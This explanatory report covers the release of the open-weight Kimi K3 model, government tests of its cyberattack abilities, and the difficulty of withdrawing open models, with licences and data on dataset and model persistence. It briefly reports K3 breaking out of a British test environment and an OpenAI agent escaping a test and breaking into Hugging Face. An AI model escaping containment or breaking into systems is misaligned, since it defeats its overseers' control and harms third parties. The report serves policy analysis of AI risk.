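Moonshot AI launched K3 on July 16 (July 17 in China) through its own apps and API. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot promised to release the weights by July 27. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which made it the largest open model yet, though Moonshot admitted that it trailed the best closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The post covered benchmarks at length, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On Kimi K3* (2026) that it contained almost nothing about risks.

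Demand overwhelmed Moonshot's computers, and after three days the company stopped taking new subscribers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model, a practice called distillation. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of possible sanctions if the government confirmed intellectual property theft, Caixin Global reported.

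The two governments' technical assessment also came out on July 23. Moonshot published the weights late on July 27, as it had promised. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reported that the files on Hugging Face totaled 1.56 terabytes and that seven companies were already selling access to the model through OpenRouter.

### What the two governments measured

UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), report two main tests in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

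The first, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can turn 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. The model progresses from crashing the software to reading and writing its memory at will, and finally to running any code the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at hacking. K3 never reached the final stage, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

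The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 computers. An attacker needs 32 steps to take it over, roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert. The testers gave K3 ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. K3 took over the whole network once. The two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven attempts out of ten.

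UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network, setting off alarms had no consequences, and the designers had deliberately left a route through the network.

The institutes called their results preliminary. They could run only selected tests because of the way K3 was hosted. They also place models on a common scale, on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. K3's position on that scale is less certain than its rivals' because it is based on ExploitBench alone. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the network. If the attempts were independent, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

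The testers also switched off the safeguards on the US closed models to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work, so the gap between K3 and the best tool a criminal could use was smaller than the scores suggest.

The assessment covers only cyberattacks. Mowshowitz found no visible safeguards against misuse in biology and no standard biological testing of open models. The institutes updated their page on August 12, so some of the figures may not have been public before the weights were released.

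### Before and after publication

Until July 27, K3 was a closed model in practice, and Moonshot could have taken the same steps with it that OpenAI took with GPT-4o. It could also have postponed releasing the weights. The only downsides would have been breaking a promise and forgoing some outside help with its capacity problem. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets a company with too few chips use "all that extra compute capacity" that others have built.

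Moonshot may have shared a few copies of the weights before publishing them. In its launch post, it mentions working with hosting partners and software maintainers to prepare for the release, and seven companies could hardly have offered such a large model on the first day without preparation. But Moonshot knew who these partners were and could have asked them to wait.

No government or company seems to have publicly asked Moonshot to delay or withdraw K3, though someone may have asked privately. The assessment contains measurements but no recommendation. According to Stan (2026), in *White House*, the White House's complaint was that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and distilled US models. A company that did neither could still publish a dangerous model.

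The US government had a voluntary review of models before release, lasting up to 30 days, but Moonshot did not submit K3, according to Mowshowitz. In June the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, but Anthropic is an American company and could cut off its customers' access. The government could threaten Moonshot's chip supply and its business in the United States, but it had no comparable way to order a company in Beijing to keep model weights private.

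After July 27, Moonshot and Hugging Face could still stop downloads from the pages they controlled but could not remove private copies. In August, after the weights were published, The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported a further hazard, that K3 had broken out of a British government test environment.

Moonshot itself warned at launch that K3 might make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, and advised people to set firmer limits in the system prompt. Since July 27, that protection has depended on every operator setting those limits.

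### The hardware needed to run K3

K3 is about 24 times the size of gpt-oss-120b, and its size restricts who can run it. Moonshot trained the model to work with 4-bit weights in a format that also stores a shared scaling factor for each block of 32 weights, which brings the average to 4.25 bits. If every weight used that format, the total would be

2.8 trillion × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.49 trillion bytes, or 1.49 terabytes.

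The published files are 5% larger, presumably because some parts of the model use a more precise format.

For the model to run at normal speed, all of this has to fit in the memory of graphics processors, with room left for the text it is processing. Yotta Labs (2026), which rents out such hardware, recommends roughly 2 terabytes of memory or more. Moonshot advises linking at least 64 chips to serve many customers efficiently, but a single group of users can manage with far fewer.

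*Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a report that the user local0state posted on the model's Hugging Face page the day after release, describes running K3 on two servers of a size that can be rented, each with eight Nvidia H200 chips. The weights took up 103 of the 141 gigabytes of memory on each chip. The model was ready 13 minutes after a cold start and produced about 17 tokens a second for one user, or 147 a second in total for 54 simultaneous users.

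The 20 chips needed just to hold the weights would cost half a million dollars at the $25,000 per H100 that Solaiman and colleagues gave. Renting is much cheaper. Spheron, another rental company, advertises enough memory for a repackaged 4-bit version at $41.76 an hour, or about $1,000 a day. That price rules out most hobbyists and many petty criminals, but a ransomware gang could afford it for a week if it expected a single victim to pay.

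K3's size makes it much harder to run than to keep. The files fit on one 2-terabyte drive, and downloading them takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Someone who could not run K3 in July could still save it and wait for cheaper hardware, so a developer withdrawing a very large model should not assume that few copies exist just because few are in use.

### Hosting companies as a point of control

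Most people who use K3 will pay a hosting company by the token rather than download the weights. On the day of release, most of the seven hosts on OpenRouter charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. NVIDIA also carries the model in its catalogue, and Chan expected large platforms such as Databricks to follow.

This makes hosts a more practical point of control for K3 than for gpt-oss-120b, which anyone with one suitable chip can run. Moonshot also has some influence over K3's hosts, because the licence requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. It might be able to end most use of K3 by asking about a dozen hosts to stop offering it.

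They would probably not end the worst use. If even one host refuses, customers can move to it within minutes, and it may be in a country where nobody will press it. Hosts would also need a reason to act. The companies serving WizardLM-2 never had an official finding of harm. Two governments made such a finding about K3, and seven hosts offered the model four days later. That is understandable, because the same assessment placed K3 well below the best closed models and did not suggest that anyone should refuse to serve it.

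Companies that rent out bare chips are a second possible point of control. They know who has rented sixteen H200s, but many ordinary customers do so, and the companies do not normally inspect what their customers run. Requiring them to inspect it would remove much of the privacy that leads people to choose open models. Checking customers' identities would be less intrusive and might deter some criminals, though others would use a front company.

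### Compressed copies and smaller models

Hardware requirements limit who can run a model only until someone makes it smaller. K3 has less room to shrink than most models because Moonshot published it already compressed.

| Version of K3 | Size of the weights | 80-gigabyte chips needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per weight | 5.6 terabytes | 70 |
| As published | 1.56 terabytes | 20 |
| 2 bits per weight | 0.7 terabytes | 9 |

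Even at 2 bits, which usually damages a model noticeably, K3 would need more than a single eight-chip server of H100s.

A computer can get around the memory limit without compressing the model. K3 divides most of its weights into 896 groups called experts and uses only 16 of them for each token, so the computer can leave the experts on its disk and load them as it needs them. Willison reported earlier in 2026 that someone had run Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, on a laptop with 96 gigabytes of memory.

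Running K3 from a drive is slow. Yotta Labs says K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, or about 55 gigabytes. A fast consumer drive reads perhaps 7 gigabytes a second, so each token would take about eight seconds if none of the weights were already in memory. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take over two hours, and a million tokens would take three months. Keeping the most frequently used weights in memory would shorten these times. A patient hobbyist could ask K3 a question this way, but could not use it to work through a company's network.

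Distillation is the more serious weakness. Anyone who can query K3 can train a small model on its answers, and that model may run on one chip. Deleting every copy of K3 would not remove the small model, and the tests by Zhu and colleagues would not link it to K3.

It is unclear how much of K3's hacking ability a small model trained on its answers would retain, and there seems to be no public test of this. Mowshowitz repeats a suggestion that if Moonshot trained K3 partly on Fable's answers, and Fable refuses to help with hacking, then K3 would have had few examples of hacking to learn from. That could explain why security researchers found it weaker at hacking than at ordinary programming. K3 rarely refuses, so a model trained on its answers would not have that gap. Closed models' refusals may therefore have slightly slowed the spread of hacking ability, and an open model without refusals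 would remove that obstacle for anyone who trains on its answers.

### The dispute over open models

While Moonshot prepared its release, the public debate was mostly about China. On July 24, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter arguing that open models are vital for security, innovation and technological independence, and asking for targeted rules instead of sweeping restrictions. Twenty-five organisations backed it at first, including Meta and Microsoft. By the following Tuesday, the day after the weights came out, 132 had signed, with Amazon, Google and OpenAI among the new names. Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies separately opposed sanctions.

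According to Caixin Global, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with much of the letter but denied that open weights inherently make security easier. He feared that China could build models more powerful than America's and use them for military advantage or repression at home, and that people could misuse such models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In his reply, he called for tighter controls on chip exports, firmer action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for the most advanced models.

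China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations of distillation and theft had no basis in fact or law, and called the American position a double standard and "AI hegemony". President Xi Jinping had called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai that month.

Some of these positions match the commercial interests of the companies that hold them. Everyone who runs K3 needs chips of the kind Nvidia sells, and K3 competes with the closed models Anthropic sells. That doesn't make either company's argument wrong, and OpenAI signed the letter even though K3 competes with its models too.

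The evidence on security was mixed. An OpenAI agent that escaped from a test had just broken into Hugging Face, which said it had used the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 to defend itself. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) cites this as complicating the view that open models are riskier. The incident shows that defenders benefit from open models, but it shows less about withdrawal, because OpenAI could shut its agent down afterwards and Moonshot cannot shut down K3.

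The US administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. Chatham House, a London think tank, argued in *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) that a ban would mainly hurt American start-ups that depend on these models, and that people everywhere else could still use K3. It also argued that the US and Chinese governments were both focused on who may have a model instead of what the model can do. A ban might have removed K3 from American hosts, including Hugging Face, which would have been a real obstacle for casual users. An attacker abroad would have needed to find a copy hosted outside the US.

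Of these proposals, only Amodei's mandatory tests would have applied while a decision could still change the outcome, and they would have needed China's cooperation to bind Moonshot. K3 did undergo a government test before publication, but nobody had both the authority and the wish to act on the result.

### Whether withdrawing K3 would have reduced the danger

If Moonshot had kept the weights private, or a withdrawal had somehow removed every copy, the benefit would still have depended on what attackers could use instead. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, web searches and other existing tools.

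Their method starts from a specific threat. The assessor estimates how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences cope, looks for evidence that open models make it worse, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. In symbols, if H(S) is the expected harm when attackers can choose from a set of tools S, then the risk added by a model m is

H(S with m) − H(S).

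A model no better, cheaper or easier to use than something already in S adds nothing, and withdrawing it achieves nothing.

In July 2026, the best open substitute for K3 was GLM-5.2. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) had just estimated that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the best closed models. Both did most of what the testers asked. A full attempt at a simulated company network cost only about $46 with GLM-5.2 and a little over a dollar with DeepSeek's weaker model.

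Withdrawing K3 would therefore have reduced the capability available to attackers by eight percentage points on ExploitBench, six of the 32 steps on the network and perhaps an occasional complete takeover. That is a modest gain, but the takeovers matter most because an attacker who only reaches step 11 doesn't profit.

The best closed models were more capable substitutes for K3, scoring well above it in July, but they come with monitoring and filters. The July scores do not support the argument Uren (2026) made in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had come close enough to make restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos pointless. UK AISI values the gap between closed and open models because it gives defenders time to fix their systems before the same abilities become available without monitoring and filters.

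That time was short in K3's case. By October 23 DeepSeek had an open model, V4.1-Flash, that scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with K3's 33.3%. A perfect withdrawal of K3 in July would have delayed open access to exploit-writing skill like K3's by less than three months, though even that delay may help defenders who are busy patching.

### K3.1 Pro

Moonshot itself applied something like the substitutes argument when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training so that the open release would not extend what freely available models could do. Moonshot again offered the model as a service first, this time promising the weights within twelve days.

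On Moonshot's exploit test, the released version of K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate. But K3.1 Pro is K3's base model with much more training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and even with the cuts it solved well over twice as many tasks as K3. UK AISI's idea of replacement depends on the successor being safer than the old model. Anyone who moved from K3 to K3.1 Pro got a more dangerous model, even though its developer had made an unusual effort to restrain it.

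Whether K3.1 Pro added much to the risk depends on the test. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was slightly better at writing exploits, so by that measure K3.1 Pro added nothing. But in December, UK AISI tested K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, and calls it the first open model to reach that level. Neither model completed the hardest network. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and that a successful attack cost about $42.

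The two results are compatible, because writing an exploit for a known flaw and carrying an attack through a whole network are different skills. But they make it risky for a developer to conclude from a single in-house test that its model adds nothing. The weights had been public for weeks when UK AISI published its result, so this time the developer did not have even four days to reconsider before release.

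The substitutes argument is also weak when developers release models in quick succession, because small additions accumulate. GLM-5.2, K3, V4.1-Flash and K3.1 Pro each added something to the one before, and at each release the developer could point out that the addition was small or that a rival had got there first. Yet in about five months, open models went from stalling a third of the way through a simulated attack to matching a closed model that had been near the frontier in June.

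It also gives rivals an excuse to wait for each other. While V4.1-Flash is available, Moonshot improves safety little by withdrawing K3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek can reason the same way about V4.1-Flash. Both could be right about their own model, yet the world would be safer if both withdrew. A developer that acts alone loses its users for almost no safety benefit, so withdrawing both models would require an agreement between competitors, or a government or platform that could apply the same rule to all of them.

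## How long withdrawn datasets and superseded models stay in use

There seem to be no published figures on how quickly people stop using a hazardous open-weight model after its developer withdraws it. The closest measurement is in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021), which counted how often researchers used two image datasets after their creators had taken them down.

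### Two datasets after their withdrawal

MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft collection of about 10 million photographs for face recognition research. Many of the people in it were fairly ordinary and had not consented, although it supposedly showed celebrities. DukeMTMC came from video filmed on Duke University's campus, and researchers used it to test systems that track a person from one camera to the next. Both datasets were withdrawn in April 2019, after an investigation criticised how their creators had collected the images and how other people were using them.

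Peng and colleagues also studied Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a 2007 collection of faces from news photographs. Its creators never withdrew it, but a disclaimer added to its website in 2019 warned people not to use the dataset to conclude that an algorithm is suitable for any commercial purpose.

The researchers first listed the derivatives of each dataset, including new datasets that reused the images or added labels to them, and models trained on the images. They then used Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, to collect papers that cited the originals or the better-known derivatives. They found 1,393 papers for DukeMTMC, 1,404 for MS-Celeb-1M and 7,732 for LFW. Many papers cite a dataset without using it, so Peng read a sample of 946 and recorded what each had used. The sample included a fifth of the papers for each of the two withdrawn datasets.

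| Dataset | Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | Through the original | Through derived datasets | Through models trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DukeMTMC | 73 | 1 | 72 | 0 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 54 | 11 | 17 | 26 |

Scaling up from a one-fifth sample gives roughly 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in 2020. The true totals are probably higher, because the researchers could not find every derivative.

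Withdrawing DukeMTMC ended downloads of the original dataset, and Peng and colleagues found nowhere that still offered it. But DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped pictures for recognising the same pedestrian again, remained available and accounted for 63 of the 73 uses. Someone had apparently produced it automatically from the original's annotations, which takes far less work than filming and labelling people from scratch.

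The original MS-Celeb-1M dataset also remained available on the Internet Archive and the file-sharing site Academic Torrents. Nearly half of its uses in 2020 were through models trained on it, and 20 GitHub repositories still offered such models. People could use these models without the photographs, just as they could use Stable Diffusion without LAION-5B.

Some of the papers from 2020 may describe work that began before April 2019 or was already under review by then, as the study acknowledges, so the figures do not show how many researchers knowingly ignored a withdrawal. They also leave out companies and governments that use datasets without publishing papers, and they do not show how much use there would have been if both datasets had stayed available.

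### Withdrawals without an explanation

Microsoft told the Financial Times that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the student newspaper for breaking the university's research rules. The team had recorded people outdoors instead of indoors and released the data without protections. But the dataset's own web page showed only an error. Neither Microsoft nor the DukeMTMC team asked people to stop using the data when withdrawing it.

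People asked on Reddit where they could still get the datasets, and two of the posts referred to the privacy investigations. Deleting the web pages also removed the official copies of the licences. Microsoft therefore made it harder for people with a copy of MS-Celeb-1M to find out that its licence prohibited sharing the data.

The creators of Tiny Images, another dataset withdrawn after criticism, did ask people to stop using it and delete their copies. Making such a request takes almost no effort, but it is unclear whether it works better than saying nothing, because Peng and colleagues did not count how often researchers used Tiny Images afterwards.

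Their proposed remedies divide the work among several groups:

- Dataset creators should announce a withdrawal explicitly, keep the licence and documentation in a permanent repository, and try to get the notice displayed wherever copies or derivatives remain. They can also require permission for derivatives outside a list of approved kinds.
- Conference committees should require authors to name the datasets they used and check whether any has been withdrawn.
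- Other researchers should study how people use popular datasets before a scandal makes it urgent.

The second remedy depends on knowing which dataset a paper used, which was often hard to establish. None of the 38 datasets the researchers examined had a permanent identifier. Only six of 60 sampled papers linked to their data, and in 42 of 446 cases the researchers could not work out what the authors had used. Models are also hard to trace, because most uploaders on Hugging Face do not name the model they started from.

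Luccioni and colleagues found in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2022) that someone re-uploaded MS-Celeb-1M within two months of its removal. They propose that whoever withdraws a dataset should publish a report covering the risks, the plan for limiting disruption, how to appeal, the timetable, who may have access afterwards and what publishers should check. The report would sit in a central repository under a permanent identifier, so that it outlasts the dataset's page.

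This would work well for models. A small company whose software failed when Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 could have looked up the reason. But the developer may not want to write the report. For benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes letting government agencies, industry groups or public-interest groups declare a benchmark obsolete and keep public lists of these decisions. These groups would make extra disclosures because their motives may differ from the developer's. A similar list for models could have given the companies hosting WizardLM-2 the official finding they never received.

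All of these proposals depend on people wanting to do the right thing once they know what it is. Peng and colleagues explicitly leave out callous and malicious users, so their study is most informative about well-meaning ones. They found hundreds of uses by academics whose work is peer-reviewed.

### Old and new versions of language models

Developers of open language models keep releasing new versions, usually without withdrawing the old ones. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of these models using downloads, derivatives and OpenRouter data. Its figures show that a new model affects people who rent access differently from people who build on the weights.

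In January 2025 Meta's Llama models processed 37.4% of the text that OpenRouter's customers sent to leading open models. By August their recorded share was zero, although nobody had withdrawn them. OpenRouter supplied data only on each month's ten most used models, so Llama models may still have had some use. Meta had released Llama 4 in April, but customers moved to Chinese models. New models can gain share even faster. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January 2026 it had 27.2% of the total.

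People who adapt models moved away from Llama more slowly than OpenRouter's customers did. Llama's share of new derivatives on Hugging Face peaked at 44% in August 2024 and was still 11% in February 2026, six months after Llama dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten. Total downloads of Llama models also kept rising after it dropped out, from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026.

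Individual versions show no single pattern. The table gives downloads up to May 23, 2026, and the average per month since each model's release.

| Model | Released | Total downloads | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | April 2024 | 42 million | 1.7 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | July 2024 | 152.4 million | 6.9 million |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | September 2024 | 133.8 million | 6.7 million |
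| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 63 million | 4.9 million |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 24.8 million | 1.5 million |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 8.8 million | 0.7 million |

Of the three successors, only Llama 3.1 has been downloaded more often than the model it followed. It came out three months after Llama 3, in the same size, and has had about four times as many monthly downloads. The other two have been downloaded less often than their predecessors, although they came from the same developers and were just as easy to download. DeepSeek's update to R1 has had half the monthly downloads of the original.

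These averages include the rush of downloads after each launch, which was exceptionally large for R1, so they don't show which version people preferred in May 2026. But a developer can't assume that people will switch just because a newer version exists.

### What the download counts leave out and inflate

Hugging Face's download counts don't include private copies. Lambert and Brand point out that the counts also leave out copies that cloud companies keep for their customers and downloads from other platforms, such as the Chinese site ModelScope.

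Automated software has the opposite effect, so an old model's download count may exaggerate how many people are using it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models. Its developers test code changes automatically, and the tests download OPT-125M, a small, old model from Meta that hardly anyone uses for anything else. Downloads like these can continue for years.

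*Economies of Open Intelligence* corrects for repeat downloads by counting each user once a day. For much of the analysis, it also excludes downloads made more than a year after a model's creation. This cutoff is sensible for measuring popularity, because automated requests make up much of the later traffic. But it also excludes downloads by people still using an old model, so the results that use it can't be used to judge a withdrawal.

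Re-uploading can also make an old model look new. Two pages with recent re-uploads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were counted among models created in the year to August 2025, and together they received 3.5% of that group's downloads, although the weights were older.

Data from hosting services come closer to measuring use, but they cover only some users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejects OpenRouter's data because the service has a limited range of customers and attracts people looking for models that no other service offers. Lambert and Brand are less worried, and report that the available measures of use show similar trends to downloads.

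Deleting a withdrawn model's page also ends its public download count, so researchers have to find the mirrors and add up their counts. A developer could partly avoid this problem by leaving the page up without the weights and asking the platform to count failed requests. If failed requests fell over time while downloads from mirrors stayed low, the withdrawal would probably be working.

### Vulnerable copies of Log4j

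Software companies have more experience replacing dangerous files that they cannot recall. Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record what they do. In December 2021 researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Log4j's maintainers released a fix within days, but the vulnerable versions stayed available on Maven Central, the main public library of Java components.

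Sonatype, the company that runs Maven Central, has measured the share of Log4j downloads that are vulnerable versions. The share was 43% a month after the vulnerability was disclosed, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*. SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* reported that Sonatype found a share of 40% later in 2022, and that it was 13% almost three years after the disclosure. It was 13% again in 2025, or about 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads, according to Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk*.

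The Log4j figures suggest that migration can stall once the attentive users have moved, whereas the worked example of pulling and replacing assumed that people abandon a model at a steady rate. The share of downloads that were vulnerable also varied by country. Among the ten countries with the most developers, it ranged in 2025 from 8% in Brazil and France to 29% in India.

Sonatype attributes the remaining downloads mostly to habit. Developers specify a version number in a project's settings, copy the settings into the next project and never look at them again. Often they do not know they are using Log4j, because it is included in another component. Programs kept requesting Stable Diffusion 1.5 from a deleted page for the same reason.

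Switching is much rarer when it takes work. Another Java component, commons-lang 2.6, has a flaw that can crash programs. A fix came out in July 2025, but only in the version 3 series, which is incompatible with version 2, so developers have to rewrite parts of their own code to get it. In the following months, 99.88% of the component's downloads were of vulnerable versions.

Replacing a hazardous model is probably harder than replacing Log4j and easier than replacing commons-lang, at least for companies that have not fine-tuned it. A company that rents a model can switch by changing the model name in its settings, though it will want to repeat its tests because the new model's answers will differ at least slightly.

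Log4j users also often have a stronger reason to update than people who keep a hazardous model. A vulnerable copy of Log4j exposes its user to attack, yet millions of downloads are still of vulnerable versions. People who keep a hazardous model may face no danger themselves, since the harm often falls on others. Some even choose the model for its hazard, whereas no honest developer wants the flaw in Log4j.

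However, a new AI model usually does the job better or more cheaply than the old one, which gives people a reason to switch even if they have never heard of the hazard. Updating to a fixed logging component improves only safety. This is why Llama could lose OpenRouter's customers in months while vulnerable versions of Log4j stayed in use for years.

### How fast new models overtake old ones

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 3, 2026), Raschka compared the dates on which open and closed models reached the same test scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If every copy of K3.1 Pro disappeared, Ergo would remain, so open models would lose at most 84 days of progress by this measure.

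Other estimates of the gap are longer. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions that anyone can look up, so public tests may overstate how capable open models are.

Open models also overtake one another quickly. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro 88 days after publishing the weights of K3. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the new model cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3 had cost at launch. Someone renting K3 could get a better model for less money, and so had reason to switch even without a safety warning.

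Some models stay popular much longer than others. Lambert and Brand compare a model's total downloads with those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. MiniMax M2.1 had 4.2 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model after a week, but only 0.8 times as many after 90 days. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 19 times as many at first and still had 20 times as many after 180 days. The newsletter Interconnects describes the use of open models as "brutally concentrated" despite the large number of releases. If a hazardous model is one of the few that stay popular, it could take a long time for people to lose interest in it.

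Rapid turnover also makes it harder to test UK AISI's claim that users abandon a harmful model sooner when it has a safer successor. Llama's customers on OpenRouter left within seven months although nobody was trying to drive them away, so a similar decline after a safer release would be weak evidence that the release caused it.

People choose new models mainly for their abilities and price, and many of the abilities that make a model useful also make it dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October 2026 GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. People who replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3, or K3 with K3.1 Pro, switched to a more dangerous model.

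When a model is hazardous because of a general ability such as hacking, attackers will eventually switch to a better one, which then poses the danger instead.

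## Licences and laws that try to reach copies already downloaded

New models draw users away from old ones, but they do not oblige anyone to stop using a hazardous model, as a licence or a law might. Both are hardest to apply to a person who downloaded a model legitimately, has kept to its terms, and still holds a copy when the model is found to be dangerous. None of the best-known licences for open models clearly lets a developer order that person to stop using it. Governments in Brussels, California and Washington have tried to act through the developer, while the British government has proposed punishing people for possessing certain models.

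### What developers can demand under their licences

Stable Diffusion 1.5 came under CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), a licence that permits most uses but forbids a list of harmful ones, such as exploiting minors, harassing people and giving medical advice. The copyright permission is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", and no clause requires anyone to delete the model. Only the patent licence can end, and a user loses it by suing over patents. An illustrator who lawfully started using version 1.5 in 2022 may keep using it, although Runway has deleted the model's page.

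Under paragraph 7 of the licence, the licensor reserves the right to restrict use of the model "remotely or otherwise", and to update it electronically. But the right to restrict covers only use that violates the licence, and the licensor has no way to exercise it on a private copy. BigScience, the research collaboration behind an earlier licence of the same type, points to paragraph 7 as one way of responding to misuse. It also warns developers that licence restrictions may not be enough once a model is openly available.

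The same paragraph requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". This is the closest the licence comes to requiring users to accept a replacement. When version 2.0 came out in November 2022, users of 1.5 had good arguments that the clause did not oblige them to switch. A different company had released 2.0, with a different text encoder, and the licence does not define what counts as a version of the same model. It also sets no deadline and no penalty. A licensor would have had to persuade a court that someone who stayed with 1.5 had lost an irrevocable permission.

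Meta has more power over users who break its rules. Its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) grants a "limited license" and does not promise that it is perpetual or irrevocable. Meta may terminate the agreement with anyone who breaches it, and that person must then delete the model and stop using it. The Llama 3.2 terms have the same clause. Suing over intellectual property in Llama 4 also ends the licence. Otherwise the agreement continues indefinitely, so if Meta discovered that Llama 4 could help someone build a weapon, it would have no ground for terminating the licence of a user who had followed the rules.

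Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the Gemma models released before Gemma 4, contain a similar but broader clause. If Google terminates a user's agreement for breach, the user must delete all copies of Gemma and its derivatives in their possession or control. Derivatives include fine-tunes and separate models trained on Gemma's answers to perform similarly to Gemma. The terms apply wherever the user obtained the copy, including from a mirror. Llama's deletion clause does not mention derivatives, and Meta's licence makes users the owners of the modifications they create, so a Llama user could dispute whether a fine-tuned model must also be deleted.

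Google's original terms, from February 2024, also required people to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma. In *Gemma*, Willison (2024) disliked this requirement because one of the main benefits of running a model yourself is that nobody can change it and break your carefully tested prompts. Google has since dropped the requirement, and the current terms state only that it may update Gemma from time to time.

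A duty to update and a right to terminate for breach could together have worked as a recall. Google could have released a safer version and treated anyone who made no effort to switch as being in breach, even if they had followed every other rule. It could then have terminated their agreements and demanded that they delete the old model. Of these two terms, Stable Diffusion's licence has only the duty to update and Llama's has only the right to terminate, so neither allows such a recall.

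Google has since given up even the right to terminate the licence for breach in the case of its newest open models. In April 2026 it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, which it had not used for earlier Gemma models. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) presents the change as giving developers autonomy, control and clarity without "prescriptive terms of service". By then, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. Most of them presumably welcomed simpler terms, and a company that wants its model to be widely used has little reason to add a recall clause that might put them off.

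The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* covers both gpt-oss-120b and WizardLM-2. It grants a perpetual, irrevocable copyright licence in the same words as Stable Diffusion's licence, but does not list forbidden uses. The MIT licence, another common choice, is much shorter. It does not contain the words "perpetual" or "irrevocable", and has no clause on termination, deletion or updates. Lawyers disagree about whether an owner can revoke a free licence that does not address the question. A developer that tried would face companies that had relied on the licence to build products.

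Moonshot AI adapted the MIT wording for its Kimi models. For K2, in 2025, it added only a requirement that very successful products display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, a business that sells access to models also needs a separate agreement before making any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

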